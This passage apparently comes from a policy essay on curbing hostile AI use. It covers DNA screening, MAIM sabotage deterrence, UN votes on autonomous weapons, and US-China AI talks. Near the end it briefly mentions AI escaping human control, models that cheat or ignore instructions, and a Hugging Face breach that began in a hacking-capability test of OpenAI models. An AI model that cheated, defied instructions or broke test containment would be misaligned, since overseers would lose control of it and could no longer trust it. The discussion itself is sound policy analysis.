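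Four months therefore looks like enough time for well-maintained software and too little for much of the equipment people depend on most. The Firefox experiment covers only one program, but WannaCry suggests that slow installation of patches is a general problem.

DNA screening is somewhat more encouraging. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They had warned the software's makers beforehand, and updated versions caught nearly all the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. But the defenders found and mostly fixed the weakness before it became public, which is the kind of preparation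 Toner has in mind.

Getting everyone to use the updated software takes longer. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to screening rules for researchers with federal funding. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials that May to revise the rules. A supplier that doesn't screen can still sell to a customer the others have refused.

Screening also does little to stop a state weapons programme, which can buy the equipment and make its own DNA. It is more useful against small groups and lone attackers, who are more likely to need a supplier.

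Governments can prepare for a capability before it arrives. Toner thought in 2025 that models able to help novices create known pathogens were already in sight, and that the time to prepare had begun. By her account, governments have now had more than a year and a half to do so. Such early warnings probably matter more than an extra month or two of secrecy, because vaccine factories and power stations take years to improve.

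Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes the models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also thinks it is much less likely to work against AI that escapes human control, because people have little experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive who feared what North Korea might do with AI, also helped write a strategy for deterring governments. He proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

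Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which gives it less reason to try. The rivals could use covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

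This logic requires rivals to notice the project in time. A data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous new model. An improvement in training methods may be invisible. A rival that relies on satellite pictures could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless data centre.

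Even a rival with excellent spies would have to decide when a project had become a bid for dominance. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, with companies releasing better models every few months. If the rival sets its red line too early, ordinary commercial research could start a conflict, but if it waits too long, the leader may already have AI that can protect it from sabotage. Governments could tell one another in advance what they would treat as crossing the line, but this would also show their rivals how far they can safely go.

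Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges by 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by expanding his nuclear programme and hiding it better. Neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas a government that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would be attacking a nuclear power that believed its future was at stake.

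The threat may still have some effect. A government might hesitate over a project that has even a moderate chance of provoking an attack, and cyberattacks are less likely than bombs to start a war. But deterrence is unreliable if it works only when both sides correctly judge the same ambiguous evidence.

MAIM fits North Korea badly. The threat is meant to deter a huge project aimed at dominating the world, while Kimsuky runs small models that somebody else trained. A saboteur could wipe the group's server, but the group could download the same models again the next day. Bombing is even less plausible. In 1994, the Clinton administration considered striking North Korea's Yongbyon reactor but held back, partly because a war could have killed vast numbers of people in and around Seoul. North Korea now also has nuclear weapons.

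Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't rely on MAIM for smaller threats. According to Toner, they want to keep dangerous models from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into the models. Those measures come too late for models that are already free to download.

The threat of retaliation still applies, at least to states. If investigators traced a biological attack that killed thousands of people to North Korea, Kim Jong Un's government might not survive the response, so he has a strong reason not to order one, however capable his AI models are. The same threat has not stopped North Korea's thefts, because no government will go to war over stolen cryptocurrency. It would also do little to deter a small group whose members expect to die. Defence therefore matters most against attackers whom retaliation can't deter.

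### The UN votes on autonomous weapons

Treaties could restrain governments without sabotage, and the one closest to being agreed would cover autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), these weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention once a person has activated them. They don't have to use AI, and a drone that an operator steers all the way to its target isn't an autonomous weapon.

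The UN General Assembly has voted repeatedly on autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does. The table gives the committee's counts, taken from Human Rights Watch (2024) for the first year, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) for the second, and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* for the third.

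| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

According to the United Nations, the full Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined the three earlier opponents. In the committee vote of 29 October 2026, all six except Burundi again voted against.

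Russia's and North Korea's votes are consistent with wanting to build such weapons without restrictions, but they are limited evidence of it, because the United States has voted the same way since 2025 and Ukraine abstained in 2024. A country that expects to be attacked may not want to give up a weapon its enemy is already using. China abstained in all three years. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China's ambiguity is calculated, since it says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe.

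UN General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but binding rules could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries that already has protocols on mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted the review conference in Geneva in November 2026 to launch negotiations on new rules. The United States had proposed a five-year process that would lead to a non-binding text.

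The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

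The result is a little better than nothing, because countries have agreed to put something in writing. But Russia is a member of the convention and can block the next step too, and North Korea has never joined.

A treaty without them might still discourage other countries from building such weapons and give them a reason to stop their companies from supplying the parts. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines works in a similar way without Russia or the United States. However, when the Assembly endorsed that treaty again in 2025, several of the treaty's members reportedly intended to leave it. Countries may abandon a ban if they come to fear an invasion.

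The drone strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia also shows how limited the effect of a treaty might be. Russia carried it out even though the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians.

### What an inspector would have to detect

A treaty is worth more if its members can detect violations. With autonomous weapons, an inspector would have to find out who or what chose the target. Two physically identical drones can differ in whether they wait for an operator to approve a strike, and a software update could remove that requirement. An inspection before a war would therefore offer little reassurance about what happens once it starts. Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

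Ukrainian experts learned a lot from the Zaporizhzhia drones' missing antennas and unencrypted computers. A state that wanted to hide how its drones operated could fit an unused antenna and encrypt the software. Stronger proof of human control would require tamper-proof records of a person approving each target. Armies are unlikely to give their enemies such records during a war.

An agreement to limit frontier training would be easier to check, because inspectors could count chips, measure electricity use and compare both with what a company declares. Toner thinks features built into the chips might one day help verify a deal between the United States and China, though they need much more work.

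The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once a capable model runs on local hardware, outsiders can no longer detect its misuse, enforce its guardrails or verify its purpose. To check what people do with small models, inspectors would need to search ordinary computers all over a country. A treaty could instead ban the weapon itself, and inspectors could look for laboratories, test flights and stockpiles. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme despite a treaty of that kind, the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention had no inspectors.

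### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

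The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency, reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but doesn't mention the military.

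These accounts are compatible, but what they describe would be hard to enforce. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target or that he switches the system on in the morning. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He seems willing to make promises to Xi but not to let an international body check them.

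The talks matter for hostile use elsewhere mainly because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Neither government wants terrorists to get better help with biology from AI, and American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have explored whether the two countries could work together against misuse by terrorists. The obvious step would be to test models for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes the weights. China would then have to give up part of a policy that wins it support abroad, since Xi has urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries. America would have to offer something in return, but it was tightening its chip rules in the week of the summit.

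### Measures that reduce both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count testing models before release as a "uniform improvement", a measure that lowers the risk of either misuse or misalignment without raising the other. Their other examples include slowing races between developers, making companies liable for harm and requiring them to check who their customers are. Publishing weights, by contrast, helps independent safety researchers but also gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

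Their claim is plausible for testing by outsiders. An evaluator with full access might find both that a model cheats or ignores its instructions and that it can help design a pathogen. The developer could then fix the first problem and restrict access because of the second. With an open-weight model, the test has to happen before release.

The Hugging Face breach complicates this, because it began in a test of the hacking ability of OpenAI's models. Evaluators need to know about that ability to judge the risk of misuse, but a rule requiring more such tests could produce more accidents of this kind. The breach also happened before OpenAI had released the main model involved, so an assessment required only before release might have come too late to prevent it.

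The remedy is better containment during tests, which outside evaluators could also check before testing starts. Outside testing would then probably lower both risks, but without better containment, its effect on misalignment is less certain than Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument suggests. A hostile state that trains its own models won't invite the evaluators in, but it would have less to download if developers elsewhere acted on the evaluators' findings.
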